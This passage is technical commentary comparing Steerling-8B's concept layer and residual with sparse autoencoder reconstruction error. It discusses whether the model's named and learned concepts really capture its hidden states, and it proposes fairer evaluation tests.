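Sparse autoencoders divide a hidden state in much the same way. Researchers train one on the hidden states of a finished language model, and it learns to rewrite each state as a sum of a few features:

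*h* = Σ aᵢdᵢ + *e*,

where dᵢ is the vector for feature *i*, aᵢ is its strength, and *e* is the reconstruction error. This error plays the same part as Steerling-8B's residual. If researchers add it back, the language model behaves exactly as before, however little the features capture. To find out how much they do capture, researchers leave *e* out and measure how far the model's loss rises.

In the closest test on Steerling-8B, removing the residual from the finished model had a small effect on several benchmarks. But Steerling-8B had already run without its residual during training, whereas the language model behind a sparse autoencoder has normally not been trained without the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The small effect therefore does not show that the concepts capture more of the hidden state than an autoencoder's features would. A fair comparison would need the rise in loss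 for both, on the same text and with the same number of active features.

A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes the model as basically a language model with a sparse autoencoder before the output layer. The post raises the concern that training the scores to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts do not affect its decisions. The identity above partly supports this concern, because unless the residual is held fixed, it cancels any change in the concept scores.

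The comparison with an autoencoder fits the learned concepts better than the named ones, which make up a quarter of the total and, unlike an autoencoder's features, have labels before training begins. The other three quarters are named only after training, so they share a weakness of autoencoder features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Korznikov and colleagues that random versions of sparse autoencoders did as well as trained ones on two common kinds of test. The company compared its learned concepts with random directions in other language models, and those directions promoted no recognisable group of tokens. A harder test would use random combinations of Steerling-8B's own 256 basic vectors. If these also promoted tokens with an obvious theme, the names would be weak evidence of what the model had learned for each concept.
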